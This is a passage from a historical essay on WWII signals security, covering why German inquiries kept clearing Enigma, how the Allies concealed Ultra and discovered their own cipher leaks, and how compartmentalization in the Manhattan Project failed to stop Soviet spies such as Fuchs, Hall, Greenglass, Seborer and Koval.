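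These explanations were plausible. Direction-finding did locate U-boats, and the British may have learned some of what was in their messages of 6 and 17 September in the way the investigators supposed. But the British were reading the cipher throughout those weeks, and codebreaking alone could have explained all three British moves that had surprised the Germans.

The suspicion of treason also had some basis. While the investigators were preparing their report, German monitors noticed that Allied agents sent many more radio messages whenever a German warship passed through the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. German command and communications centres also had serious leaks. The navy therefore tried to protect itself against traitors and lost code books by limiting the new Triton cipher to eight naval commands and six U-boat flotillas, and by treating its introduction as more urgent.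 Some vessels were using Triton by 5 October, but all 15 Allied convoys that month still evaded the patrol lines.

In December Dönitz told the Naval War Staff that a "special source" had confirmed that U-570's crew destroyed its cipher material. Prisoners might have sent this news home in letters, using a prearranged code. British intelligence might have let the news through, or even supplied it.

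Triton's fourth rotor shut the British out in February 1942, although the German navy had not correctly diagnosed the problem. The change could have helped the navy test the old cipher, because if convoys had then stopped avoiding the patrol lines, the old cipher was probably the leak. But the United States had entered the war in December and Dönitz had sent boats to its poorly defended coast, so results from before and after February would have been hard to compare.

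### The alarms of 1943 and 1944

Dönitz suspected his codes again in early February 1943, some weeks after Bletchley Park broke Triton, the U-boat cipher. The Naval War Staff again judged them safe and turned its attention to Allied radar. The U-boats' spectacular successes against convoys in March made Dönitz certain that his messages were secure. But the British were still reading Triton only intermittently and often late, so the U-boats could have a good month even though the cipher was broken. When heavy losses came in May, the navy had no other cipher ready to replace it. The navy's leaders dismissed persistent rumours of compromised codes as Allied propaganda meant to damage the crews' morale.

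The strongest signs came in August. German staff reviewed the meetings where U-boats refueled and resupplied at sea, and found that Allied forces had visited every one between 3 and 11 August, a marked change from the previous period. They considered whether the Allies had broken Enigma, but Meyer finds that they treated this only as a tentative possibility.

On 10 August a warning arrived through Switzerland that the Allies had for several months been deciphering the naval codes that carried orders to U-boats. "All commands are read," the warning read, according to *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy* (2014), another post on the blog that covers the Wicher case. The warning was essentially correct. The Abwehr attributed it to a Swiss-American secretary in a high position in the US Navy Department. Meyer reports that the Abwehr considered this source its best agent in Washington, while the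 blog post allows that the person may only have talked to Swiss diplomats or intelligence officers.

The navy's cipher security department replied that the enemy could not possibly be reading the navy's messages continuously. It accepted that the enemy might have recovered cipher material from a sunken U-boat, so it ordered a change of settings with the keyword "Andromeda".

Operators made these changes using a keyword kept in a sealed envelope. In an example from a history of the Allied work on naval Enigma, each ship holds an envelope marked Perseus containing the word Danzig. When ordered, the operator opens it and uses the word's letters to alter the settings on his printed sheet. D is the fourth letter, so he adds four to each rotor number, starting again from one after eight. Rotors 2, 7 and 5 become 6, 3 and 1. A, N and Z change the ring settings in the same way. The letter I is ninth,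 so he moves every letter on the plugboard nine places along, and a cable between A and F now joins J and O.

An enemy with a stolen key sheet would then have had to find the alteration. For the rotors and plugboard, that meant trying 8 rotor orders with 26 pluggings each, or 208 combinations, whereas an unknown key had 336 possible rotor orders and about 140 trillion pluggings. According to the history, the device had some "nuisance value". It would have had even less effect on a codebreaker who was finding each day's settings from a crib, because the altered settings were just another key to solve.

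"Andromeda" could also have tested whether stolen key sheets were the cause. If they were, the change should have stopped the Allied visits to U-boat meetings for a while, so continued visits would have made theft a poor explanation. The naval high command eventually conceded that the enemy had almost certainly read the U-boat ciphers for a short period in 1943, because some Allied attacks had no visible explanation. But it maintained that the enemy could have done so only by capturing all the cipher material, including the keyword, or by getting it from a traitor.

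In March 1944 the Allies sank the submarine UIT-22 and the tanker *Brake* at a rendezvous in the Indian Ocean, and again no sighting could explain how they knew of it. Some Allied officers feared that using signals intelligence this way would reveal that they were reading German ciphers. According to the Naval Submarine League, Dönitz was again reassured that direction-finding could explain the losses, and the navy made no basic changes to the U-boat ciphers. Meyer, by contrast, describes a "cipher crisis" that led the navy to introduce special settings for each U-boat.

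Both accounts could be true, since giving U-boats individual keys left the machine itself unchanged. American bombes built for the four-rotor machine had made Allied codebreaking fast and reliable from September 1943, but the individual keys disrupted it late in 1944.

### Why the inquiries kept clearing the cipher

Ratcliff's study of the surviving naval inquiries, *Search for Security*, criticises the investigators for flawed methods and for refusing to take rather obvious signs seriously. One flaw is plain in the October 1941 report, where the investigators looked for the most probable source of each incident separately. For any single British success, that was usually direction-finding or a sighting, so this method could have led them to conclude that the cipher was secure almost regardless of how many incidents they examined. Dönitz had asked a better question when he wondered why his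 planned lines did worse than chance encounters. In another log entry he ruled out coincidence because it "cannot always be on one side".

The naval investigators also preferred capture and betrayal to codebreaking as explanations. These seemed more likely to them and were easier to remedy. An admiral could shorten a distribution list or send out a keyword within days, but if the machine was at fault, the armed forces would have had to replace tens of thousands of machines in wartime. No surviving evidence shows that an investigator consciously reasoned this way, but the easier remedies may have made capture and betrayal easier to accept as explanations.

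The German naval communications division both issued the navy's ciphers and judged their safety. According to *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a wartime history by the US Navy's codebreaking organisation, OP-20-G, one section of the division was responsible for naval codes, ciphers and their security, and another for intercepting and breaking foreign traffic. By late 1944 both answered to Rear Admiral Stummel. *German Cryptologic Effort* describes how Germany's cipher bureaus had combined the two tasks since the First World War. Combining them made sense because codebreakers know how ciphers fail, but naval investigators who found that the enemy had broken Enigma would have been condemning their own division's work. When army cryptographers examined the navy's Enigma procedures in 1944, they pronounced them "totally inadequate" for security.

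In August 1943, the month of the warning from Washington, the communications division set up a section to study Allied radar and other location devices. U-boat crews had to report on these devices. The staff tried to explain every underwater sound that crews reported, and considered new kinds of sonar, search buoys, bluff and marine life. Headquarters radioed a stream of these analyses in the U-boat cipher, so American codebreakers could follow the navy's fears and misconceptions as it searched for the source of the Allies' knowledge. Frowein did not begin his study of Enigma's security until July 1944, almost a year after the radar section started work.

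The services also shared too little of what they knew. Meyer attributes some of this to Hitler's 1940 order restricting information. Because of that order, the armed forces' cipher department never learned of the warning from Washington. According to Times Higher Education's review of Ratcliff's book, the services collaborated poorly in general, and one might spend years attacking a foreign system that another was already reading. A plan for reform came late in the war, but jealousy between departments and lack of time kept it from being introduced effectively.

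Ignorance does not excuse the navy's response to the warning from Washington in August 1943, because the navy had known for more than a year of evidence that an enemy had already read Enigma once. Meyer writes that the naval high command apparently did not know about the Wicher affair, but he also mentions that its representatives were at some of the interrogations. According to the army's war diary, two naval officers, Stummel and Singer, met army and Abwehr staff about the case in April 1942 and asked for closer cooperation on Enigma. In September 1943 Singer went with Pietsch to question a Polish intelligence officer in the Neuengamme concentration camp.

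### Blindness or suspicion

Ratcliff's judgement seems fair for the naval inquiries, but the rival explanations were better supported than she allows, at least in summary. Allied aircraft and radar were a growing danger to U-boats. On 9 August 1943, for example, an American naval aircraft sank U-664. To a German officer, such a loss looked much the same whether the aircraft had come across the boat on patrol or had been sent to the area because of a decrypt. The Allies used decrypts to decide where to search, then found the boats with aircraft, ships and radar. Radar was therefore often a correct explanation of how a U-boat was sunk, even when it did not explain why an aircraft was nearby.

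Direction-finding works only if the target transmits, and radar has a limited range. Neither could easily explain how a convoy avoided a silent patrol line that no aircraft had seen, or how Allied forces reached every meeting at sea for nine days in August 1943. Only treason or access to the ciphers fits such cases well, as Dönitz had concluded after the Cape Verde incident. Treason also became less convincing each time the navy reduced the number of people who knew its plans and the signs returned.

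Meyer disagrees more fundamentally with the view that the Germans were blind to the threat. He argues that from 1943 they acted as if they knew that a large, mechanised Allied effort was attacking Enigma. The German air force's chief signals officer had already banned sending operational orders by radio when the Allies landed in North Africa in late 1942, saying that Enigma was only partly secure. Rommel's operational orders went by undersea cable. In 1943 the Germans removed the markers that showed which key a message used, and in Italy alone they had 11 keys in use at once. For the Ardennes offensive of 1944 they sent operational orders by courier and kept radio silence. An air force technical sergeant recalled that intelligence reports used codewords for Allied units in case the enemy was deciphering Enigma.

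Wartime papers support Meyer better than postwar interviews do. Senior German cryptographers told their interrogators that Enigma was unbreakable, but the army's war diary and the testimony of more junior men show less confidence. The senior men had reason to exaggerate, because they used Enigma's supposed security to justify their failure to break Typex, the British cipher machine. Meyer also quotes notes from lectures by Lieutenant General Gimmler, who coordinated cipher security studies across the armed forces. Gimmler warned that the Americans were attacking ciphers with the most modern mechanical devices.

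Precautions are weaker evidence of suspicion than Meyer suggests. Armies routinely change keys and use couriers, and *Case ‘Wicher’* points out that the Germans had been improving Enigma's security since the 1930s. Many of the measures make as much sense against traitors and captured key sheets as against codebreakers. In March 1944 the army studied how a disloyal clerk might betray a daily key. It found that five message settings chosen by prior agreement with the enemy would be enough, and that the German monitors would not notice. Much of the army's cipher organisation vanished at the end of the war before Allied investigators could find its people or documents, so it is hard to tell how far its suspicions went.

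Meyer's best evidence is how the Germans treated their cipher teleprinters. After the Allies captured one model, which they called Sturgeon, in North Africa, the German air force banned its use for secret messages. By Meyer's account, the Allies were not reading Sturgeon, which was much harder to break than another model, Tunny. They were reading Tunny in great volume, but they did not capture a Tunny machine until after Germany surrendered, and the Germans trusted it completely. If the precautions had been routine, the Germans should have treated Tunny the same way as Enigma. They seem instead to have reacted to news of a capture or a break, and they never received any about Tunny.

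So both readings can be right about different people. Ratcliff's explains why the naval department repeatedly cleared its own cipher. Meyer's explains the many new restrictions and keys from 1943 onwards, and why army cryptographers were more suspicious. But Meyer does not claim that the Germans discovered their traffic was being read, since they never made the simple changes that would have made it unreadable. They looked for traitors and for captured keys, but kept the same machine. At security conferences between November 1944 and January 1945, officers were still worrying that the machine had not changed during the war.

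## How the Allies hid their reading of Enigma and missed the reading of their own codes

The Allies partly chose which incidents the German investigators could study. Suppose the Allies located a hundred U-boats from decrypts and flew an aircraft over each one before attacking. The survivors would report an aircraft every time, and headquarters, counting these reports honestly, would attribute all hundred losses to air patrols. If no aircraft could reach a U-boat, the Allies might call off the attack, leaving no incident to study.

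### The rules for using Ultra

Ultra, the intelligence the Allies gained by breaking high-grade enemy ciphers, would last only as long as the Germans trusted those ciphers. *Enigma*, an economic study of the U-boat war (Oehlen, 2025), quotes an Admiralty directive ordering that the "source must never be jeopardized" by an operation that might make the enemy suspicious.

The Allies protected Ultra partly by telling very few people about it. *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977) describes the practice. Kenneth Knowles had tracked U-boats for the US Navy in Washington. Only three people at his headquarters handled Ultra, in a locked room that nobody else could enter, and perhaps half a dozen senior officers knew Ultra existed. The Americans did not tell their operational commands. The British let more people know, because their commands were closer together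 and could talk over scrambled telephones.

This secrecy had a drawback, because officers who have not been told the reason for a route are probably more willing to leave it. Knowles recalled routing a convoy of fuel tankers south of the Azores, but the escort commander turned north to refuel in calmer water. U-boats caught the convoy, and only two tankers reached port. Knowles did not say whether the commander knew the reason for the route.

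The Allies also wanted the Germans to see another explanation for each attack. Knowles said that the Americans never attacked without a sighting or a direction-finding bearing to back up the decrypt. According to a 1945 report by a senior Bletchley Park officer, cited by Oehlen, Allied forces in the Mediterranean attacked Axis supply ships only when there was clearly a second source, such as air reconnaissance. Bletchley Park sometimes asked the Admiralty to credit reconnaissance in its statements to the press. The British also spread a rumour that they had a new very-long-range radar, which may have encouraged the German navy's long search for an explanation in Allied radar.

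Sometimes the Allies held back altogether. After a run of successful attacks in 1944, Admiral Cunningham, the head of the Royal Navy, advised suspending operations against U-boats. Oehlen knows of no systematic account of how often this happened.

The Americans came close to breaking their own rule at a refuelling rendezvous in the western South Atlantic, where they sank a U-boat tanker and two other boats. Their cover story was a questionable aircraft sighting and a partial bearing. Knowles's British counterpart, Rodger Winn, signalled him, "Too true to be good". The commander of a U-boat that escaped questioned the security of German communications, but his superiors trusted the cipher and did nothing.

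### What each use of a decrypt risked

Decrypts were most valuable for steering convoys away from U-boats. Rohwer, a German naval historian, calculated that U-boats intercepted 4% of North Atlantic convoys in the summer of 1941, when Bletchley Park was reading their messages immediately. The figure was 18% later that year, when decrypts came with short delays, and 34% in the second half of 1942, when there were no decrypts. But each convoy that avoided a patrol line, and each U-boat that an aircraft surprised, made the Germans a little more likely to change the cipher and end later decrypts.

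Oehlen models this choice as a two-period game. In the first period, the Allies decide how many U-boats to try to sink. Luck raises or lowers the number sunk, and the Germans see only the total. If the total is too high for luck and ordinary methods to explain, the Germans replace the cipher, and the Allies fight the second period without decrypts.

Let H be the number of boats the Allies would sink in a period if secrecy did not matter, and L the number they would sink without decrypts. Let W be the width of the range over which luck can move the total, and β the weight the Allies give to the second period. Their best target is then

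s = H × [1 − β(H − L) / 2W]

In an invented example, H = 10, L = 4, W = 8 and β = 1. Without decrypts the Allies would sink between zero and eight boats, so the Germans become certain of a leak when they lose more than eight. If the Allies aim for ten, they have a 75% chance of revealing the leak. Under the formula they should aim for 6.25, which cuts the risk to 28%. If the range due to luck were twice as wide, they could aim for about eight.

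The Germans knew exactly how many U-boats they had lost but had only a rough idea of how many merchant ships were at sea. The model therefore predicts that the Allies would use decrypts freely to move convoys and more sparingly to attack U-boats. It also predicts bolder attacks towards the end of the war, when fewer future decrypts were at stake.

The real German investigators were slower to suspect the cipher than the Germans in the model, so some of the Allies' restraint may have been unnecessary. Meyer points out that the Allies kept the source even after the Germans learned of the Polish success, although Allied security doctrine assumed that any such knowledge would destroy it. He also doubts that Ultra's long survival proves the rules worked. The Allies could see that the Germans kept using Enigma, but they could not see why.

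### Even dates, odd dates and ships sunk

Oehlen used the German schedule for changing Enigma settings to test whether faster codebreaking saved ships. Bletchley Park's naval bulletins show how long codebreakers took to find the U-boat key on 522 days between November 1943 and May 1945, which was 30 hours on average. The Germans changed the plugboard every day but changed the inner settings (the rotors and rings) only on odd dates. On an even date, codebreakers who had solved the previous day's key already knew the inner settings, and they found the new key about eight hours sooner on average. Busy or dangerous days might also have changed how hard the codebreakers worked, but there is no reason to expect more of those days to fall on even dates.

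U-boats hit about 0.17 fewer merchant ships per day on even dates than on odd ones, or 23% of the daily average. U-boat sinkings showed no similar pattern.

The evidence is fairly weak. The difference is only just statistically significant, and the shipping figures cover a longer period than the key-breaking times. They go back to August 1941, with a gap for most of 1942. When Bletchley Park could not read the U-boat cipher, U-boats still hit about 0.12 fewer ships on even dates. Chance could easily produce that, because losses were higher and more erratic in those periods, but it is uncomfortably close to 0.17. Even-date keys also took about 26 hours to break on average, many of them after the day was over, so it is unclear why the benefit would show up on the same date.

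Oehlen treats this result as suggestive and relies more on 43,272 decrypted U-boat messages from December 1942 to May 1945. Oehlen compares boats whose position had just appeared in a decrypt with other boats on patrol. The exposed boats sank about 80% fewer merchant ships for at least five days, probably because the Allies rerouted convoys around them. But the Allies sank only one extra U-boat for every 90 positions they decrypted. Boats did not report at random, so the comparison was not an experiment, though leaving out messages that mentioned convoys changed the results little.

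Most of the extra U-boat losses were among the more successful commanders, and the effect was larger in 1944 and 1945 and in waters under American control. This pattern fits deliberate restraint, especially since land-based aircraft could reach British waters more easily. But decrypts often arrived late, escorts were scarce, and radar and air cover improved during the war. Oehlen cannot fully separate these causes from restraint. Using a simulation based on these results, Oehlen estimates that decrypts saved 421 merchant ships, about 40% of those the Allies would otherwise have lost in that period.

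Oehlen's figures give little support to the idea, common in popular stories about Ultra, that commanders generally let their own side's ships sink to protect the source. After a decrypt exposed a U-boat, its sinkings of large ships, small ships and ships without cargo all fell by more than 80%. These averages cannot rule out sacrifices in individual cases, but the targets the Allies spared were mainly German.

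Such stories also assume that the Allies knew nearly everything in advance. Beesly, who had helped track U-boats at the Admiralty, blamed Frederick Winterbotham's bestseller *The Ultra Secret* for spreading that impression. In October 1941 the Allies twice used decrypts to reroute convoy SC 48, but a U-boat on its way to a new patrol line met it by chance, and the convoy lost nine ships.

The historian Clay Blair, quoted in Chris Intel Corner's *WWII Myths* (2012), rejects another popular claim, that decrypts let the Allies wipe out the U-boat tankers in the summer of 1943. The Allies sank nine of the 12 tankers at the front, but a US Navy study of 1952 credits decrypts with only two. Aircraft accounted for most of the others, helped by Dönitz's order that U-boats stay on the surface and fight.

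### Naval Cipher No. 3

Meanwhile the B-Dienst, the German navy's codebreaking service, was reading Allied convoy messages sent in Naval Cipher No. 3. To encode a message, a clerk looked up a number group for each word or phrase in a codebook, then disguised the numbers arithmetically. The Naval Historical Society of Australia says the British introduced the cipher for transatlantic messages in June 1941, while The Independent's *Revealed* gives October and dates the German break to March 1942. By December 1942 the B-Dienst was reading 80% of the messages. New British precautions then shut it out until February 1943, after which it sometimes read orders to convoys 10 or 20 hours before the convoys moved.

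Each navy was now using decrypts to outmanoeuvre the other without knowing that the other was doing the same. Rohwer describes how this affected convoy ON 166 in February 1943. On the 18th the B-Dienst reported the convoy's position, and Dönitz formed a long patrol line across its path. Bletchley Park read his order the next day, and the Allies sent the convoy south. The B-Dienst picked up the new course that same day, so Dönitz added four boats to the south-east. Bletchley Park read that order too, on the 20th, but by then a U-boat had found the convoy. The Germans sank 15 ships over six days and lost two U-boats.

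Allied losses reached 120 ships in March 1943. The broken Allied cipher explains only part of these losses. Rohwer estimates that just 6 to 10% of the B-Dienst's decrypts came in time to be useful, and Bletchley Park had trouble reading the U-boat cipher for part of that month.

The Allies had difficulty proving the leak for much the same reason as the Germans. If a German message mentioned a convoy, a U-boat might have sighted it, or German staff might have worked out its date from the regular sailing timetable. A German message that repeated the contents of a particular Allied one was better proof. *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942*, taken from a Bletchley Park report of June 1943, lists such pairs. In one, the Allies sent a message about American merchant shipping on 8 July 1942, and the same information appeared in German traffic on 29 July. In another, news of the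 sinking of a Norwegian freighter appeared in German traffic four days after the Allied message.

The Independent says that Bletchley Park had discovered by 1 November 1942 that the Germans had broken the cipher. The American history *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence* dates the proof to May 1943, six months later. Perhaps the analysts were convinced months before they could convince the Admiralty. According to Rohwer, a decrypted signal to U-boats that referred to the Germans' own radio intelligence finally confirmed the suspicion. The Admiralty took about seven months to replace the cipher if we count from the earlier date, but only weeks if we count from the later one.

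### The American attaché in Cairo

Colonel Bonner Fellers, the American military attaché in Cairo, sent Washington detailed radio reports on British troops and plans. In 1941 an Italian team that specialized in entering embassies copied an American codebook at the US embassy in Rome. Chris Intel Corner (2015) describes how the Italians gave Germany a copy and Hungary supplied the tables that the Americans used to disguise the code groups. The Germans began reading the messages in December 1941. When the Americans changed the tables, the Germans worked out the new ones, because they still had the codebook and the reports followed a standard form.

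The CIA's *Lost Keys El Alamein* explains that Fellers's messages were easy to spot because they carried one of two Washington addresses. According to Warfare History Network, the Germans took about two hours to identify, decode and translate one. Field Marshal Rommel, who commanded the German forces in North Africa, called Fellers his "good source". The source lasted six months and 11 days, according to HistoryNet.

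According to the encyclopedia article *Bonner Fellers*, Fellers reported "Believe that code compromised" on 2 February 1942 and was told that the code was secure.

At Bletchley Park, an analyst named Storey was assigned to trace the leak. New Lines Magazine's *The Espionage That Won and Almost Lost the War at El Alamein* describes the Enigma messages she received, including two sent to Rommel's headquarters on 2 May that quoted "a good source" and each named a British division unfit for combat. The British already considered Fellers a possible source, and by 10 June they were convinced. The Germans lost access to his messages on 29 June, 19 days later and nearly five months after his own warning. Meyer notes that the Americans then gave the attaché a cipher machine.

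An Italian intelligence man also revealed the leak. According to an American diplomatic telegram published by the NSA, he told a friend in the Vatican that the Axis had deciphered a message from Cairo about British weakness in Libya, and that the message had helped persuade Rommel to advance as far as he did.

Accurate decrypts could still mislead Rommel, because Fellers's judgement was sometimes wrong. *Bonner Fellers* cites the historian John Ferris, who argues that Fellers's belief that the British were about to collapse encouraged Rommel's failed drive for Alexandria.

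### Why the Allies found their leaks

Enigma decrypts revealed both leaks. German commanders used Enigma to pass on what their codebreakers had learned, so the Allies could look for their own secrets in German messages. American codebreakers later exposed Soviet spies in a similar way through the Venona decrypts.

Until they had that evidence, the Allies showed no better judgement than the Germans. Fellers received the same kind of assurance as Dönitz, and the Admiralty was slow to replace the convoy cipher. The British did even worse with the Interdepartmental Cypher, which several ministries and the armed services shared. Chris Intel Corner (2014) recounts that the Germans captured its codebook at the British consulate in Bergen in May 1940 and used it to solve messages for three years. A security investigation in 1942 found that users were handling the cipher badly, but the British did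 not change the codebook until 15 June 1943.

The Germans were reading enemy messages too, so access alone cannot explain why they failed to discover that Enigma was broken. According to Weapons and Warfare, the B-Dienst decrypted an Allied report on 27 April 1943 that placed five U-boats within 150 miles of a point in the North Atlantic. Dönitz found this "disquieting" because no boat in the area had used its radio for several days. Direction-finding could not have located them, so the report might have revealed that the Allies were reading Enigma. Dönitz soon dismissed his communications chief, partly for other reasons, but kept the cipher.

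Such clues were rare because the Allies hid the origin of what they knew. The Allied messages that the Germans solved usually gave only approximate U-boat positions, which Oehlen notes German analysts took as a sign of direction-finding. In Washington, Knowles received Ultra by secure teleprinter. German signals, by contrast, sometimes cited the B-Dienst or "a good source". The Allies therefore had more evidence that their codes were being read than the Germans did, which probably explains most of the difference in what the two sides discovered.

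Differences in judgement may explain some of the rest. In 1942 the British Army captured a German signals intelligence company in North Africa and, according to Meyer, then changed all its own systems. After the Wicher discoveries of 1939 the Germans only adjusted Enigma, but new machines would have cost them far more than a new codebook cost the British.

The Allies still needed to check their ciphers after switching to Naval Cipher No. 5 in June 1943. Rohwer describes the switch as an almost complete blackout for the B-Dienst, but the American history records that by October and November the Allies had proof that the Germans were reading the new cipher too.

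## Compartmentalization and Soviet espionage in the Manhattan Project

In June 1943, General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, met the physicists Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer to decide what information their laboratories could exchange. Compton directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where scientists studied how to make plutonium, and Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where others were designing the bomb. The three men agreed that the laboratories would exchange only information that helped the work at both. They named the people who could take part and ruled out any exchange about production reactors, military weapons or timetables. For the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago and talk in person.

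Groves called this kind of compartmentalization "the very heart of security". Soviet intelligence obtained the design of the bomb anyway, mostly from people whose jobs required them to know it. Groves also lacked the kind of evidence that had exposed the leaks in Allied ciphers, because the Venona codebreakers began reading Soviet intelligence messages only after the war.

### Need to know

The need-to-know rule also applied within each site. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's official history, *Security and the Manhattan Project*, supervisors were to divide staff into small teams and stop them from inspecting or discussing each other's work.

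Geography helped compartmentalize the project. Uranium separation took place at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, plutonium production at Hanford, Washington, and bomb design at Los Alamos, so someone at one site saw little of the others. The Army broke up plant blueprints so that no single reader could easily work out what the plant was for. It told companies not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and had plant managers spread their orders for raw materials across several suppliers. Most workers did not know what their own plant made, and at one of the uranium plants, officials gave them a plausible but false explanation.

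The Army also tried to keep the subject out of print. Its staff searched about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for revealing remarks. On 28 June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, cyclotrons or a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. Censors began reading the mail at Los Alamos late that year.

A halt in publication can itself reveal secret work, however. American and British physicists had largely stopped publishing on nuclear fission before the Army took over. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history from the US Department of Energy, a young Soviet physicist named Georgii Flerov noticed the gap and wrote to warn Stalin in April 1942. Soviet intelligence had already heard of British and American talk about a bomb in September 1941, probably from John Cairncross, a private secretary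 in the British government. Groves therefore never had a chance to hide the project's existence from Moscow, though he did not know this.

Everyone on the project went through a routine clearance. Investigators looked more closely if a person's record suggested a risk or was too thin, as it often was for scientists who had recently arrived from abroad. But Groves would employ someone of doubtful loyalty if he needed their work. Oppenheimer had given money to communist causes, and his wife and brother were former party members. On 29 June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer, Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance the next month, calling him "absolutely essential to the project".

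Many scientists thought that compartmentalization slowed them down. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that it had delayed by 18 months the realization that the project could produce enough light uranium for bombs. Another physicist, Edward Condon, left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that he was trying to do a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". But Groves thought people worked better if they stuck to their own tasks. Both sides had an interest in the answer, and neither claim was tested by running the project another way.

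Groves accepted freer discussion inside Los Alamos. Designing the bomb involved theoretical physicists, explosives experts, metallurgists and electrical engineers, and a change in one part could force changes in others. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to allow a regular colloquium where the scientific staff could discuss the bomb as a whole. The laboratory remained fenced off, but people inside could learn much more than people at the production plants.

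### What the rules could not prevent

Compartmentalization reduces the number of people who can betray the whole secret. As an invented example, suppose a project employs 10,000 people, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of being a spy. The chance that at least one spy knows the whole design is over 99.9% if everyone knows it and about 5% if only 50 people do. But if the work requires 500 people to know it, the chance is about 39%, and no rule can lower it further without stopping the work.

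The real odds were probably worse, because a foreign intelligence service tries hardest to recruit the people who know most. People who understand what they are building also have more reason to volunteer, since a machine operator who doesn't know the product is a bomb cannot decide that an ally should have it.

A foreign service can also combine information that the project kept separate. Soviet officers received material from several sites and could compare sources, which most of the project's own staff could not do.

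### Five spies

The main secret at Los Alamos was implosion, the method used to detonate the plutonium bomb. Shaped blocks of high explosive, called lenses, surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it from all sides at once until it can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A small initiator at the centre releases neutrons to start the reaction at the right moment.

**Klaus Fuchs** was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, he offered the Soviet Union information on British atomic research in late 1941. He went to New York with a British team in late 1943, worked on a method of separating uranium, and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. Carr and McGehee (2021), the laboratory's own historians, write in *The fourth atomic spy* that Fuchs knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb because he played a major part in developing it.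 He gave detailed accounts of the design to Harry Gold, an American chemist, who passed them to Soviet officers. The need-to-know rule could not have kept the design from him, because his work required knowledge of nearly all of it.

Fuchs's clearance depended on a series of people who trusted one another. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who recruited Fuchs for the British atomic project, vouched for him. Fuchs got his clearance despite MI5's concerns, according to Kassimeris and Price (2023) in *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’*. The British police had a German report that he was a communist, but they discounted it because it came from the Gestapo. According to the research blog Coldspur, he began secret work in May 1941, before the checks were complete. When he came to America, Groves accepted Britain's assurance that it had cleared the whole team, and the project never asked the FBI to investigate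 him.

After the war, Fuchs returned to Britain to work at Harwell, the country's atomic research establishment. Its security officer had doubts about him, and MI5 watched him for several months from January 1947 but found nothing. Kassimeris and Price explain that Fuchs had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts, so there was no spying to observe.

The codebreakers exposed him. They had read Soviet messages about an agent, code-named REST, who had handed over a scientific paper in June 1944. On 29 August 1949, theday the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the FBI received a copy of the paper from the Atomic Energy Commission, the Manhattan Project's successor, and found that its author was K. Fuchs. The FBI also had his name in a notebook from a Canadian spy case and in a captured German list of communists and Soviet agents, but neither had led anyone to him. He confessed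 in January 1950.

Theodore Hall was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014) recounts that he graduated from Harvard at 18 and joined the project in 1944. That October he visited the Communist Party's office in New York and eventually met Sergey Kurnakov, a military writer for a Soviet paper. He gave Kurnakov a report on the laboratory's scientists and the basic science of implosion. Hall's information was less detailed than Fuchs's, but OSTI describes it as an important supplement and confirmation. Soviet officials worried that the Americans might be feeding them false designs, and a second account from someone who did not know about the first made such a deception much less likely.

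Hall was already a communist when the project hired him. The fuller background checks typically focused on people from abroad, which may be why an American teenager with a Harvard degree passed. Venona revealed his spying, and the FBI questioned him in the early 1950s, but he admitted nothing and the government would not disclose the decrypts in court. Hall had also used a different courier, so Gold's testimony was useless against him (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). He was never charged, and the public learned of his spying in the mid-1990s.

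David Greenglass, an Army machinist, reached Los Alamos in August 1944 and helped make moulds for the explosive lenses. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg recruited him that November, and in mid-1945 Greenglass sent Rosenberg a crude sketch of the implosion bomb with 12 pages of notes. Compartmentalization probably limited what he could betray, since he knew his own part of the bomb far better than the rest.

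Greenglass joined the Young Communist League in early 1943, more than a year before the Army assigned him to the project. Investigators had another chance to notice him in early 1945, when the Army Signal Corps dismissed Rosenberg after learning that he had belonged to the Communist Party. Greenglass still kept his post at Los Alamos until February 1946. The FBI found him in June 1950 by tracing Fuchs to Gold and then Gold to him.

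**Oscar Seborer** was not publicly known as a Soviet spy until 2019, when *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified him from FBI files. He was an Army technician who arrived at Los Alamos in December 1944. His group developed the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators, and he also worked on preparations for the first nuclear test, in July 1945.

Several members of Seborer's family were active communists, but he had no recorded trouble with security officers until 1949. That August his commanding officer at a Navy laboratory recommended removing him as a security risk, but a review board overturned the recommendation. Seborer left the country in July 1951 and eventually settled in Moscow. The FBI first suspected him of spying in 1955, when a lawyer named Isidore Needleman confided in Jack Childs, a communist who was secretly an FBI informant. In a note that he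 then burned, Needleman told Childs that Seborer had given the Soviets the formula for the atomic bomb.

Historians still do not know what Seborer passed. Needleman, the go-between, had reason to exaggerate the operation. According to a 1947 Soviet message, however, Seborer's group "had hardly been used for work", although Klehr and Haynes think the group may have supplied a different Soviet service earlier. In 2020 the New York Times claimed that Seborer probably knew more than the other Los Alamos spies. The Los Alamos National Laboratory rejected this claim after consulting its records. Seborer would have known the firing circuit well but had only a limited view of the project, and Fuchs knew far more.

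**George Koval**, a Soviet spy who never worked at Los Alamos, was born in Iowa in 1913 and moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932. He returned to the US in 1939, to New York, as a trained agent of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. In August 1944 the US Army sent him to Oak Ridge as a health physics officer with top-secret clearance. People who monitor radiation have a legitimate reason to visit many parts of a plant, so the job may have taken him across the divisions meant to contain a spy. He gave the Soviets information about Oak Ridge's facilities. In June 1945 the Army transferred him to Dayton, Ohio, where he obtained information about the polonium initiator and passed that on too.

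The Army evidently either did not discover that Koval had spent years in the Soviet Union or did not take it into account. He received an honourable discharge in 1946, sailed for Europe in 1948 and never returned. He became widely known as a spy only in November 2007, the year after he died, when Vladimir Putin gave him Russia's highest honour.

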